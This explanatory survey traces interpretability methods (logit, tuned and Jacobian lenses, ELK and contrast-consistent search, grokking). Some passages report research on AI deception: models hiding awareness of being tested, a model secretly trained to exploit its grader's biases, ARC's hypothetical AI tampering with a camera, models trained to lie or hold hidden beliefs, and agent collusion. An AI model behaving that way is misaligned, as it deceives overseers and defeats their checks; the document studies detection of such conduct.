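$$A_\ell = \arg\min_A \sum \lVert A\,h_\ell - h_L \rVert^2,$$

where $h_L$ is the final-layer state. This tries to reproduce the final state itself, and the tuned lens only the prediction made from it. Regression is much cheaper, but it counts an error in every entry of the state, including entries that hardly affect the prediction.

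Din and colleagues were more interested in saving computation. In a 24-layer GPT-2, stopping early while still agreeing with the full model 95% of the time saved an average of 3.3 layers using their matrix and 1.4 using the raw logit-lens readout. For BERT, a model that fills in missing words, the figures were 4.8 and 3.5. Matrices fitted on Wikipedia worked almost as well on news text for BERT, and somewhat less well for GPT-2.

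Belrose and colleagues describe *Jump to Conclusions* as simultaneous work, and Din and colleagues call the tuned lens concurrent. But *Jump to Conclusions* lists the tuned lens paper as "to appear", with its title and all eight authors, so Din and colleagues had probably heard of it before it was public. That puts the pair in the "shared people or conversations" grade. Copying is still unlikely, because the two methods were fitted differently and had different purposes. Each group left a comparison with the other's method to future work. Belrose and colleagues also took the problem from the forum post, while Din and colleagues took it from Geva's earlier papers, the first of which had raised the question of whether the coordinates change between layers.

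### Anthropic's Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find concepts that a model holds and could put into words, whether or not it is about to do so. Like both 2023 methods, their *Jacobian lens* replaces the later layers with a matrix, but they calculate the matrix from the model's derivatives instead of fitting it.

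A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives how much one number in the final stream changes when someone nudges one number in an earlier stream. The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers average it:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The readout is then

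$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, then $J_\ell h_\ell = h_\ell$ and the formula becomes the logit lens. In the cat-and-dog example, $J_\ell$ swaps the two entries, as the tuned lens's matrix does. It does not include the constant $(5, 0)$, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

A matrix fitted by regression can differ from the Jacobian when entries of the stream are correlated. Suppose two entries always rise together in the training text, but the later layers use only the first. The regression can't separate their effects and may give each a weight of one half. The Jacobian gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, because changing the second has no effect on the output. On an unusual prompt that produces $(0, 2)$, the regression gives 1, while the Jacobian gives the correct value,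 0.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked it to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. Swapping the soccer direction for the rugby one made the model answer "Rugby". They also told it to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", though neither word was in the text.

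The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these word directions. For a typical concept, only 6–7% of the variance of the model's representation lies in the J-space. Yet when they swapped one concept for another using only that part, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the remaining 93% or so. They compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information that many brain processes can use, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

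The lens matters for safety mainly because it can show what a model does not write down. In tests of misbehaviour, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens when the model had not written that it suspected a test, and suppressing the directions for those words could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit its grader's biases.

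Gurnee and colleagues found the tuned lens less useful than the plain logit lens for revealing unspoken intermediate steps. On prompts that need such a step, the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the final answer. This 2023 method is trained to predict the model's output, but by 2026 the researchers wanted the steps in between. The logit lens showed much of the same structure as the Jacobian lens, but less reliably and mostly in later layers.

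### One replication that largely worked and one that did not

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, for a public review and sent him an advance draft. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he accepted the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He thought the lens would be a useful but limited tool for investigating odd behaviour, and he expected many false positives. He was also wary of the experiments in which suppressing a word such as "eval" changed what the model wrote next, because the intervention may only stop the model from saying the word, which then changes the rest of the text.

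Nanda and two MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, using only 25 short prompts to compute the Jacobian. The experiments on naming a concept and on holding one in mind worked, though more weakly than in Claude, as did those on multilingual text and typing errors. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda attributed this to either mistakes in the set-up or a weaker model. On questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate country, so that result doesn't show that the model reasons in two steps.

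Nanda also noticed that, in Anthropic's comparisons, most of the new lens's measured gain over the logit lens came from including effects on later tokens. A version that counted only the effect on the next token scored just slightly better than the logit lens. This complicates the paper's account of the new lens as a correction for coordinates that change between layers. However, Gurnee and colleagues told him that even the restricted version looked better in earlier layers, which the scores may not capture well.

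A self-described beginner got a much worse result on GPT-2. In the 124-million-parameter version, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's eventual next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers. In the 355-million-parameter version, it ranked the token higher at only one of 23 layers, where the two were effectively tied at ranks 220 and 221. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the next few tokens, which should have been its strength.

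The tester ruled out some simple explanations. Setting the matrix to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly, so the code was probably right, and increasing the text samples from 30 to 150 changed little. Omitting the first tokens of each sample improved the early layers' ranks up to twentyfold, though not enough to catch up. Nanda's group had skipped the first four tokens for a similar reason: their activations are unusually large.

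The test covers only two small models, both from the family on which the logit lens works best. It also scores the Jacobian lens mostly on recovering the next token, although Anthropic built it to find concepts that may never appear in the model's output. Models this small probably do little multi-step reasoning within a single pass, so there may be few intermediate steps to find. The result therefore has almost no bearing on Claude or Qwen. It is still evidence against assuming that the averaged Jacobian will work better than the identity in any transformer. It also suggests one reason why nobody popularised the method earlier. Someone who tried it in 2020 on the model nostalgebraist used might well have got worse results than with the logit lens and dropped it.

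### Dates and credit

| Date | Work | What replaces the later layers | Credit to the 2020 post |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | *interpreting GPT* | Nothing (the identity) | – |
| December 2020 | Geva and colleagues | Nothing (the identity) | Not cited |
| March 2023 | Belrose and colleagues | A matrix and a vector, trained to match the output | Cited; author thanked |
| March 2023 | Din and colleagues | A matrix, fitted by regression | Not cited |
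| July 2026 | Gurnee and colleagues | The average Jacobian | Logit lens named as a special case |

The first repair to the logit lens came 31 months after the post, and Anthropic's version came almost six years after it. Both openly build on the post. The tuned lens was developed in parallel with *Jump to Conclusions*, but Belrose and colleagues thank nostalgebraist for discussions that led to their paper. Gurnee and colleagues call the Jacobian lens a refinement of the logit lens, and also acknowledge earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues, who used Jacobians to map a subject to a related fact, such as Miles Davis to the trumpet.

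Other researchers took up Anthropic's version much faster. By November 2026, *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) had applied it to collusion between AI agents, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) had examined whether it could reveal that a model recognises it is being tested but doesn't say so. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, still traces the method to nostalgebraist and describes the Jacobian as replacing the identity that the 2020 post assumed.

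## Finding what a model knows without labels: ARC's problem and a Berkeley method, from 2021

The logit lens and its successors show which words a model is close to producing, but a model can produce false words while its activations contain the right answer. It may be repeating a common misconception or giving users the answer they want to hear. In December 2021 ARC published a report on how to recover answers that a model represents internally but does not output. A year later a group based mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, published a method that seemed to do this for existing models without labelled examples. The frontier labs published their work later. Google DeepMind refuted the Berkeley method, and Anthropic introduced a new one in a paper co-written by the Berkeley paper's lead author.

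### ARC's diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, takes a plan and forecasts what the security camera will show, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. Some plans tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor must predict the tampering to forecast that footage correctly, but people who see only the footage can't tell that the camera has been tampered with.

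An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply answers only for cases they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would match those answers. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has computed. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree wherever people label correctly, but the human simulator fits the labels better where people make mistakes. If somebody tampers with the camera undetectably, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe even if it is gone.

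ARC wanted a training method that would work in the worst case, however the model represented the world. The report describes a series of proposals and gives a counterexample to each. One proposal was to compare the reporter's answers across many inputs and penalise contradictions. The counterexample was a reporter that learns to look consistent without being honest. Christiano and colleagues suspected that such a strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone could establish the truth, but they thought this argument was far from conclusive.

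In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for better ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals received and $274,000 awarded. Most proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered, and ARC said it had underestimated how much they would converge. Sixteen people or teams won prizes for versions of the same idea, which was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI. Few records of repeated ideas include the unsuccessful attempts, as this one does. But everyone had started from ARC's report, which probably explains much of the agreement.

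The prizewinners also show how small the field was. They included Hoagy Cunningham and Adam Jermyn, who later worked on the two rival sparse-autoencoder papers of 2023, and Vikrant Varma, who later co-wrote DeepMind's refutation of the Berkeley method.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses neither the reporter nor human labels. It trains a linear probe using only the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

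The Berkeley method starts with a set of yes-no questions. For each one, such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". Exactly one of the two is true, but the method does not use labels showing which. The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations.

The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Suppose one entry of the activation is 10 higher when the text ends in "Yes" and 1 higher when the statement is true. For the cats question, the entry is 11 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". For "Is 22+59=237?", where the correct answer is no, it is 10 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". The averages are 10.5 for "Yes" and 0.5 for "No". Subtracting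 them leaves $0.5$ for the correct answer and $-0.5$ for the wrong one in both questions, so the entry now depends only on whether the statement is true.

The probe then turns each normalised activation into a probability that the statement is true. If $p^+$ is its probability for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ its probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

$$L = \underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+,\,p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

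A probe that gives 0.9 to the true statement in every pair and 0.1 to the false one has a consistency term of zero, because its two probabilities add up to one, and a confidence term of $0.1^2 = 0.01$. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything is also perfectly consistent, but its confidence term is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so training favors the first probe. The two probes would tie without the confidence term. The consistency term is also necessary, because a probe could otherwise get a perfect score by giving zero to both statements.

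However, a probe that gives 0.9 to every *false* statement also has a loss of 0.01. The method can sort statements into two groups but can't tell which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test questions and kept the better result, which uses a little label information and guarantees a score of at least 50%. They suggested that conjunctions could identify the true group without labels. A claim like "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so such claims should land more often in the false group. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang put this into practice in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper.

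### Results on six models

The researchers tested six language models on ten datasets covering film and product reviews, news topics, logical inference, common sense and other tasks. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. "Zero-shot" below means asking the model directly. Calibration adjusts the model's answers so that it chooses each option half the time.

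| Method | Uses labels to train | Average accuracy | Variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | No | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | No | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | No | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Top principal component | No | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) | Yes | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by an average of four points, closing about a quarter of the gap to the probe trained with labels. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from one model, T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. For RoBERTa, CCS did slightly worse than asking the model. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, which suggests that it had learned something more general than positive sentiment.

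In the experiment closest to ARC's concern, Burns and colleagues tried to make models give false answers by starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that the model contained information about the right answers that its outputs did not reflect, or the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, since the models behaved much the same when the opening questions had *correct* answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they did not test the method on models that actively lie because they knew of no suitable set-up.

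### How far the work was independent of ARC

The Berkeley paper cites ARC's report and describes its problem as similar, except that ARC sought a worst-case theoretical solution and the Berkeley group wanted a method that worked on current models. The group thanks Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes (another winner in ARC's contest) for discussions about the work's longer-term impacts, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for suggesting experiments and providing resources early on. The case therefore belongs in the "shared people or conversations" grade.

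The Berkeley group drew on ARC's report for the problem but appears to have developed the solution itself. ARC had considered having people check a reporter's answers for consistency a year earlier, whereas CCS looks for consistency inside the activations. Burns has also described developing the method largely without ARC's proposals. He became convinced that such a method should be possible, got early signs of success by looking for the direction in which the activations varied most, and reached the two-term loss after several rounds of changes.

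Neither Burns nor Christiano thought CCS had solved ARC's problem. Burns said the paper did not show that anyone could separate what a model believes from what a person would say. He saw it as evidence that methods without labels could work at all, which mattered because people won't be able to label the hardest questions when models know more than they do. Christiano doubted that doing without labels was the important part. He argued that if a model represents truth very simply, as a single direction, then honest answers are simpler than almost any way of cheating, and a probe trained on labels should find them too. He was mainly unsure whether more capable models would still represent truth that simply.

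### Contrast pairs do most of the work

The first serious doubts came from individual researchers. In May 2023 Scott Emmons pointed to a result in the Berkeley paper's tables. The Berkeley team had applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the two activations in each pair. PCA reached 70.1% accuracy, almost as high as CCS, without using a consistency loss, so most of the performance came from the contrast pairs.

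The similarity has a mathematical reason, which Nora Belrose, lead author of the tuned lens paper, worked out. Let $a$ and $b$ be the readings of the "Yes" and "No" activations along some direction. Both average zero after normalisation, so

$$\text{Var}(a-b) = \mathbb{E}[a^2] + \mathbb{E}[b^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[ab].$$

The first two terms are large when the readings are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the readings have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. PCA therefore favors nearly the same properties as the CCS loss.

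Other critics questioned whether the direction represented truth. Robert Huben suggested in December 2022 that a model able to play many roles might contain many truth-like features. In March 2023, Fabien Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. In mid-2023, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. They argued that consistency alone can't guarantee finding truth, which ARC had suspected before the method existed.

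### DeepMind's proof and experiments

A DeepMind team had been enthusiastic about CCS and spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with it. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) explain why they gave up. They cite all the earlier critics and thank Burns and Roger for comments or discussions, so they were openly following up on earlier work. They added two proofs and a set of controlled experiments.

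The first proof starts with any property $h$ that divides the questions in two, such as whether a question contains the letter Q. Questions with the property get $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$, and the others get the reverse. Each pair of probabilities adds up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. The classifier answers "yes" to every question containing a Q, whether or not that is correct.

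The second proof extends this to probes that are less than certain. It replaces each probability $p$ with $1-p$ on any chosen set of questions, so 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. This flips the probe's answers to those questions but leaves the sum of the two probabilities as far from one as before. The original loss slightly favours low probabilities, so its confidence term would change from $0.2^2$ to $0.1^2$. With a corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike, the total stays the same. Any probe can therefore be converted into any other classifier without changing the corrected loss.

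These proofs show that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. To test both, the team ran experiments on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of T5. In one experiment they added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts asking whether a film review was positive, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, for CCS and the other label-free methods. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy, while others that differed only in their random starting values did not.

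It is odd that a linear probe could learn this, because both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a direction for "Banana" alone would give both the same probability. If that probability were 0.9, the loss would be $0.8^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.45$, far higher than if both were 0.5. The probe can succeed only if the model has a direction for the *combination* of the added word and the answer. The DeepMind team reported seeing such directions in plots it did not publish.

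In a more realistic version, each prompt included a sentence giving the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. Probes on an instruction-tuned version of T5 did this clearly only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs, since a probe that only checked whether her word matched the answer would give the same results.

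A third test avoids that problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. She classifies a few example texts correctly but always misclassifies companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give about companies, while still classifying other topics well. PCA and a simple clustering method mostly gave the right answer, so the subtler distraction had less effect.

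An ordinary probe trained with labels did well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answer. Users of a label-free method wouldn't necessarily know what distractions their own data contained, though no real dataset has "Banana" at the end of half its questions. The choice between reasonable prompts also affected accuracy. On questions designed to expose common misconceptions, the methods did better when the prompt told Chinchilla to interpret each question literally.

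### Whether truth-like features are few or many

Burns had an answer to part of this criticism. He expected a model to have only a few truth-like features, perhaps few enough that researchers could list them all and work out which one represented the model's own beliefs. On a question too hard for any person, a feature for "what a human would say" should give a probability close to 50%, while a feature for what the model believes should give one close to 0% or 100%.

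Farquhar and colleagues think there will be many such features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. The DeepMind team also argued that a simulated character need not know less than the model, because an advanced AI could represent the beliefs of another advanced AI. Burns's test would then fail, because both features would be confident. The team was over 95% confident that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and about 70% confident that label-free consistency methods in general would not.

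The second estimate rests mostly on argument. Neither side had counted the truth-like features in a model. When the DeepMind team tried to show CCS picking up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. The evidence against CCS itself is much stronger, because the proofs remove the theoretical reason for expecting it to find truth and PCA accounts for most of its success.

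Other papers found further limits or proposed repairs. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (August 2023) pointed out that every training set in the Berkeley paper had equal numbers of each correct answer, and showed that an imbalance could stop the method from working. Checking the balance requires labels, which weakens the claim that the method needs none. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses distracting features by normalising clusters of similar examples separately. In the banana experiment, this would mean subtracting one average for the "Banana" prompts and another for the "Shed" prompts. This can remove a distraction that divides the data into visible groups, but it doesn't identify which remaining feature is knowledge.

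### Tests on models that know better, and the return of the idea

Critics and supporters agreed that the field needed better tests. On ordinary questions, a model's beliefs, its answers and the views of an average person mostly coincide, so a high score doesn't show which of them a probe has found. Researchers at EleutherAI took up ARC's problem for much the same reason as Burns. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* explains that the usual method, asking the model what it knows, may not be enough when the model knows things that people don't. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly in certain contexts. Because the researchers create the errors, they can check whether a probe recovers the right answer when the model gives the wrong one.

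By June 2025 Burns, who had championed the idea of doing without labels, was pursuing it at Anthropic. He co-wrote *Unsupervised Elicitation* with Wen, Ankner and others, which describes a way to fine-tune a model on labels it has produced itself, with none from people. This worked about as well as training on human labels for spotting common misconceptions, checking solutions to school mathematics problems and judging how helpful a reply is. An assistant built this way from the base version of Claude Haiku 3.5 outperformed one trained similarly with human supervision.

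This is a much stronger practical result than the four-point gain of 2022, but it comes from changing the model's output. CCS tried to read a belief from the activations, whatever the output was. People can also check the answers to all three tasks, so success doesn't rule out ARC's human simulator, which would do well on them too.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that reading beliefs from activations is still unreliable. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors. When he prompted 31 ordinary models, with up to a trillion parameters, to lie, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. He also trained 13 reasoning models to hold hidden beliefs, and used their written reasoning to confirm that they believed the opposite of what they said. On these models, the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. The fourth, a judge that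 read the written reasoning, still worked well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected for beliefs that showed up in the reasoning.

The other study concerns role-play, which Huben had worried about in 2022. To test whether probes track the truth or a character's beliefs, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, told three models to adopt personas with false views, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the true and false answers came from the same persona. Some probes may have failed because they track the character's beliefs, but a probe can also fail because truth was correlated with something else in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues recommend training data that separates truth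 from what it was correlated with.

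## Reverse-engineering grokking on modular addition, from 2022

A language model takes so many steps to reach an answer that researchers can rarely explain how it got there, but networks trained only on simple arithmetic are small enough to trace from input to output. In August 2022 Neel Nanda, who had recently left Anthropic, traced one that showed *grokking*, meaning that it memorised its training examples and then, thousands of training steps later, suddenly began to answer new ones correctly. OpenAI had discovered the effect, and researchers there and at MIT had already seen part of the mechanism. Researchers at Meta and Google later explained more of it.

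### OpenAI's puzzle

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, January 2022) described small transformers that learned to fill in tables of mathematical operations, including one for division modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round to zero when they reach the modulus, like hours on a clock, so 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 7. The network trained on half of the division table and had to work out the rest. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3.

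Within 1,000 training steps the network had learned the half of the table it was trained on almost perfectly. Its accuracy on the other half was little better than chance for 100,000 steps, then climbed to nearly 100% by about a million, long after most engineers would have stopped the run. This late improvement was puzzling because training changes a network to reduce its errors on the training examples, and by then almost none were left.

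When the network had plenty of data, it learned both halves at about the same time. With less data, it still reached 100% but took much longer. In one task, removing 1% of the training data added 40–50% to the median time. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all the network's weights towards zero, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes the researchers tried.

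The OpenAI paper also contained a strong clue to the mechanism. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers formed a loop, and each step around the loop added 8. They noted that networks trained on modular arithmetic tended to arrange numbers in circles or cylinders, but didn't work out how the network used the circle.

### A project outside the labs

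Nanda had co-written Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits. He wrote in *Interlude*, a short note on his blog, that he had left the company a few months earlier and had been trying some independent research. On 15 August 2022 he and Tom Lieberum published the first results as a forum post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned by studying its weights and activations. The post lists reasons why the work might matter for safety, but Nanda admits there that he thought of them afterwards and really did the work because he was on holiday and the problem hooked him.

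Lieberum had found that even a one-layer transformer without the usual normalisation would grok, and that its weights and activations formed regular waves. Nanda worked out what the waves were for. He told Daniel Filan in a podcast interview that this took a week and a half of staring at the weights and another week or two of refinement.

The post became a paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in January 2023 (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists three of its five authors as independent researchers and the other two, Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt, as members of the University of California, Berkeley. Chan did much of the writing and tested whether the results held for other networks, and Steinhardt suggested presenting the results as measures of progress. Nanda and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, which classed it among its top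 25% of papers.

Nanda's training at Anthropic clearly mattered to the project, although the company did not employ him or direct the work. The paper thanks Anthropic's interpretability team, especially Chris Olah, for mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened". Its methods and notation also come from the team's published work.

### The algorithm

The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 112 and must output $a+b$ modulo 113, which it does by turning addition into rotation.

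The embedding first places each number on several circles. For a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the point

$$\big(\cos(w_k a),\ \sin(w_k a)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

The frequency is the number of times the points go round the circle as $a$ increases from 0 to 113. This step is easy for a network because the embedding is a lookup table, and storing 113 values of a cosine is no harder than storing any other 113 values.

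Next, the attention and MLP layers combine the two points. If $a$ sits at $(x_a,\ y_a)$ and $b$ at $(x_b,\ y_b)$, the standard identities for the cosine and sine of a sum give

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = x_a x_b - y_a y_b, \qquad \sin(w_k(a+b)) = y_a x_b + x_a y_b.$$

The result is the position of $a+b$ on the same circle. Going past 113 wraps around the circle, so the network needs no separate step for the "modulo" part. The multiplications are the difficult step, because most of a transformer's operations only add and rescale.

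Finally, the network scores every possible answer $c$ by rotating backwards by $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big).$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. The same kind of identity turns $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ into a weighted sum of the two numbers computed in the previous step, so one matrix is enough to compute it.

A smaller case is easy to check by hand. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with frequencies 1 and 2. On the first circle, 3 sits at $(-0.90,\ 0.43)$ and 5 at $(-0.22,\ -0.97)$. The identities give a cosine of $0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62$ and a sine of $-0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78$, which is where 1 sits. The scores are then:

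| Candidate answer $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone would give the right answer, but by a margin of only 0.38. With both frequencies the margin is 1.60, because the wrong answers that score nearly as high as the right one on one circle score much lower on the other. Modulo 113, the margin on a single circle is only about 0.0015, so a network that used one frequency would need very large weights to give a confident answer. The network Nanda studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The choice seems arbitrary and changes from one training run to the next.

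### Evidence from weights and ablations

Researchers looking for waves may find them in noise, so the paper tests the account in several ways. A Fourier transform, which breaks a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, showed that the embedding contained sizable amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies. The later layers used five of those six.

The matrix that turns neuron activations into output scores could use a different direction for each of the 113 answers. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from just ten, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error under 0.55% of its size. The neurons' output along each of those ten directions matched the predicted cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$, with more than 90% of the variance explained each time. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

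The most convincing evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers delete part of a network's computation and see how its performance changes. Deleting the ten directions raised the loss (the measure of error) from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. Keeping only the waves at the five frequencies in the output scores lowered the loss by 70%. The explanation therefore covers what the network needs, and much of what it leaves out was slightly harmful noise.

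### Two progress measures and three phases

A progress measure is a quantity that changes smoothly while visible behaviour still looks flat, so it shows that a sudden change is coming. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to work by Boaz Barak and colleagues on a different toy problem, published about a month before Nanda's post. Barak's group started from theory, whereas Nanda and colleagues found their measures by reverse-engineering a trained network and then looking for the same parts earlier in training.

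*Restricted loss* is the network's loss when researchers keep only the waves at the five key frequencies. It shows how well the general algorithm would do without interference from memorised answers. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when researchers delete only those frequencies, which shows how well the network could do by memory alone.

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the two measures split its training into three phases.

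| Phase | Passes through the training data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the second phase the network gradually builds the rotation algorithm and relies less on memory, though it appears to have stopped learning. Its answers to new questions stay bad because the memorised part still adds confident but wrong outputs. Weight decay then removes the memorised part, which uses large weights and no longer helps much. Accuracy on new questions jumps suddenly as a result, even though the algorithm behind it formed gradually.

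Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the boundary between the second and third phases is less sharp than their names suggest. A bigger limitation is that both measures require the five frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have computed them during the original run. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come. These problems were still common in November 2026, when the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) noted that researchers usually derive progress measures from a finished mechanism and apply them retroactively. It describes grokking as the controlled setting that has shown these measures most completely.

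### Who else was close

Three months before the forum post, physicists at MIT had published their own explanation. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, plotted a transformer's embeddings during training and saw them form a circle as the network began to generalise. Most of their theory concerns ordinary addition, where the embeddings form a straight line instead. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same vector as those of 6 and 8, a network that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will also answer 14 for 5 + 9, without having seen that sum in training.

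The MIT group used this to predict how much data a network would need. Training examples that share a sum constrain the embeddings, and below about 40% of the table there are usually too few of them to determine the whole arrangement. Real networks showed a threshold at about the same fraction. This explained why a good arrangement of numbers leads to generalisation and why too little data prevents it. Nanda's contribution was to trace what a transformer does between the embedding and the answer, which the MIT group had not done.

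Both projects started from OpenAI's paper, and Nanda thanked one of the MIT authors, Eric Michaud, for discussions, so they are closer to successive steps than to a parallel discovery. A better candidate is the work of an unnamed DeepMind researcher who, Nanda told Filan, had independently come up with the same algorithm. Nanda took this as a sign that people who worked on the problem would reasonably converge on that algorithm, but he didn't say when the researcher found it.

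In January 2023 came *Grokking modular arithmetic*, by Andrey Gromov (2023) of Meta AI and the University of Maryland. Gromov cites the August post, so he knew that the algorithm existed, but he approached the problem from the other end. Instead of decoding a trained network, he wrote down weights that solve the task. His network has no attention, and each neuron squares its input, which supplies the multiplication:

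$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2A + \tfrac12\cos 2B + \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B).$$

Here $A$ is $w_k a$ plus a random shift, and $B$ is $w_k b$ plus another. Only the term $\cos(A+B)$ is useful. Gromov chose output weights that undo the shifts for that term, so it adds up across neurons. The other terms keep their random shifts and mostly cancel, more completely as the number of neurons grows. When he trained such networks from scratch, they ended up with nearly the same weights.

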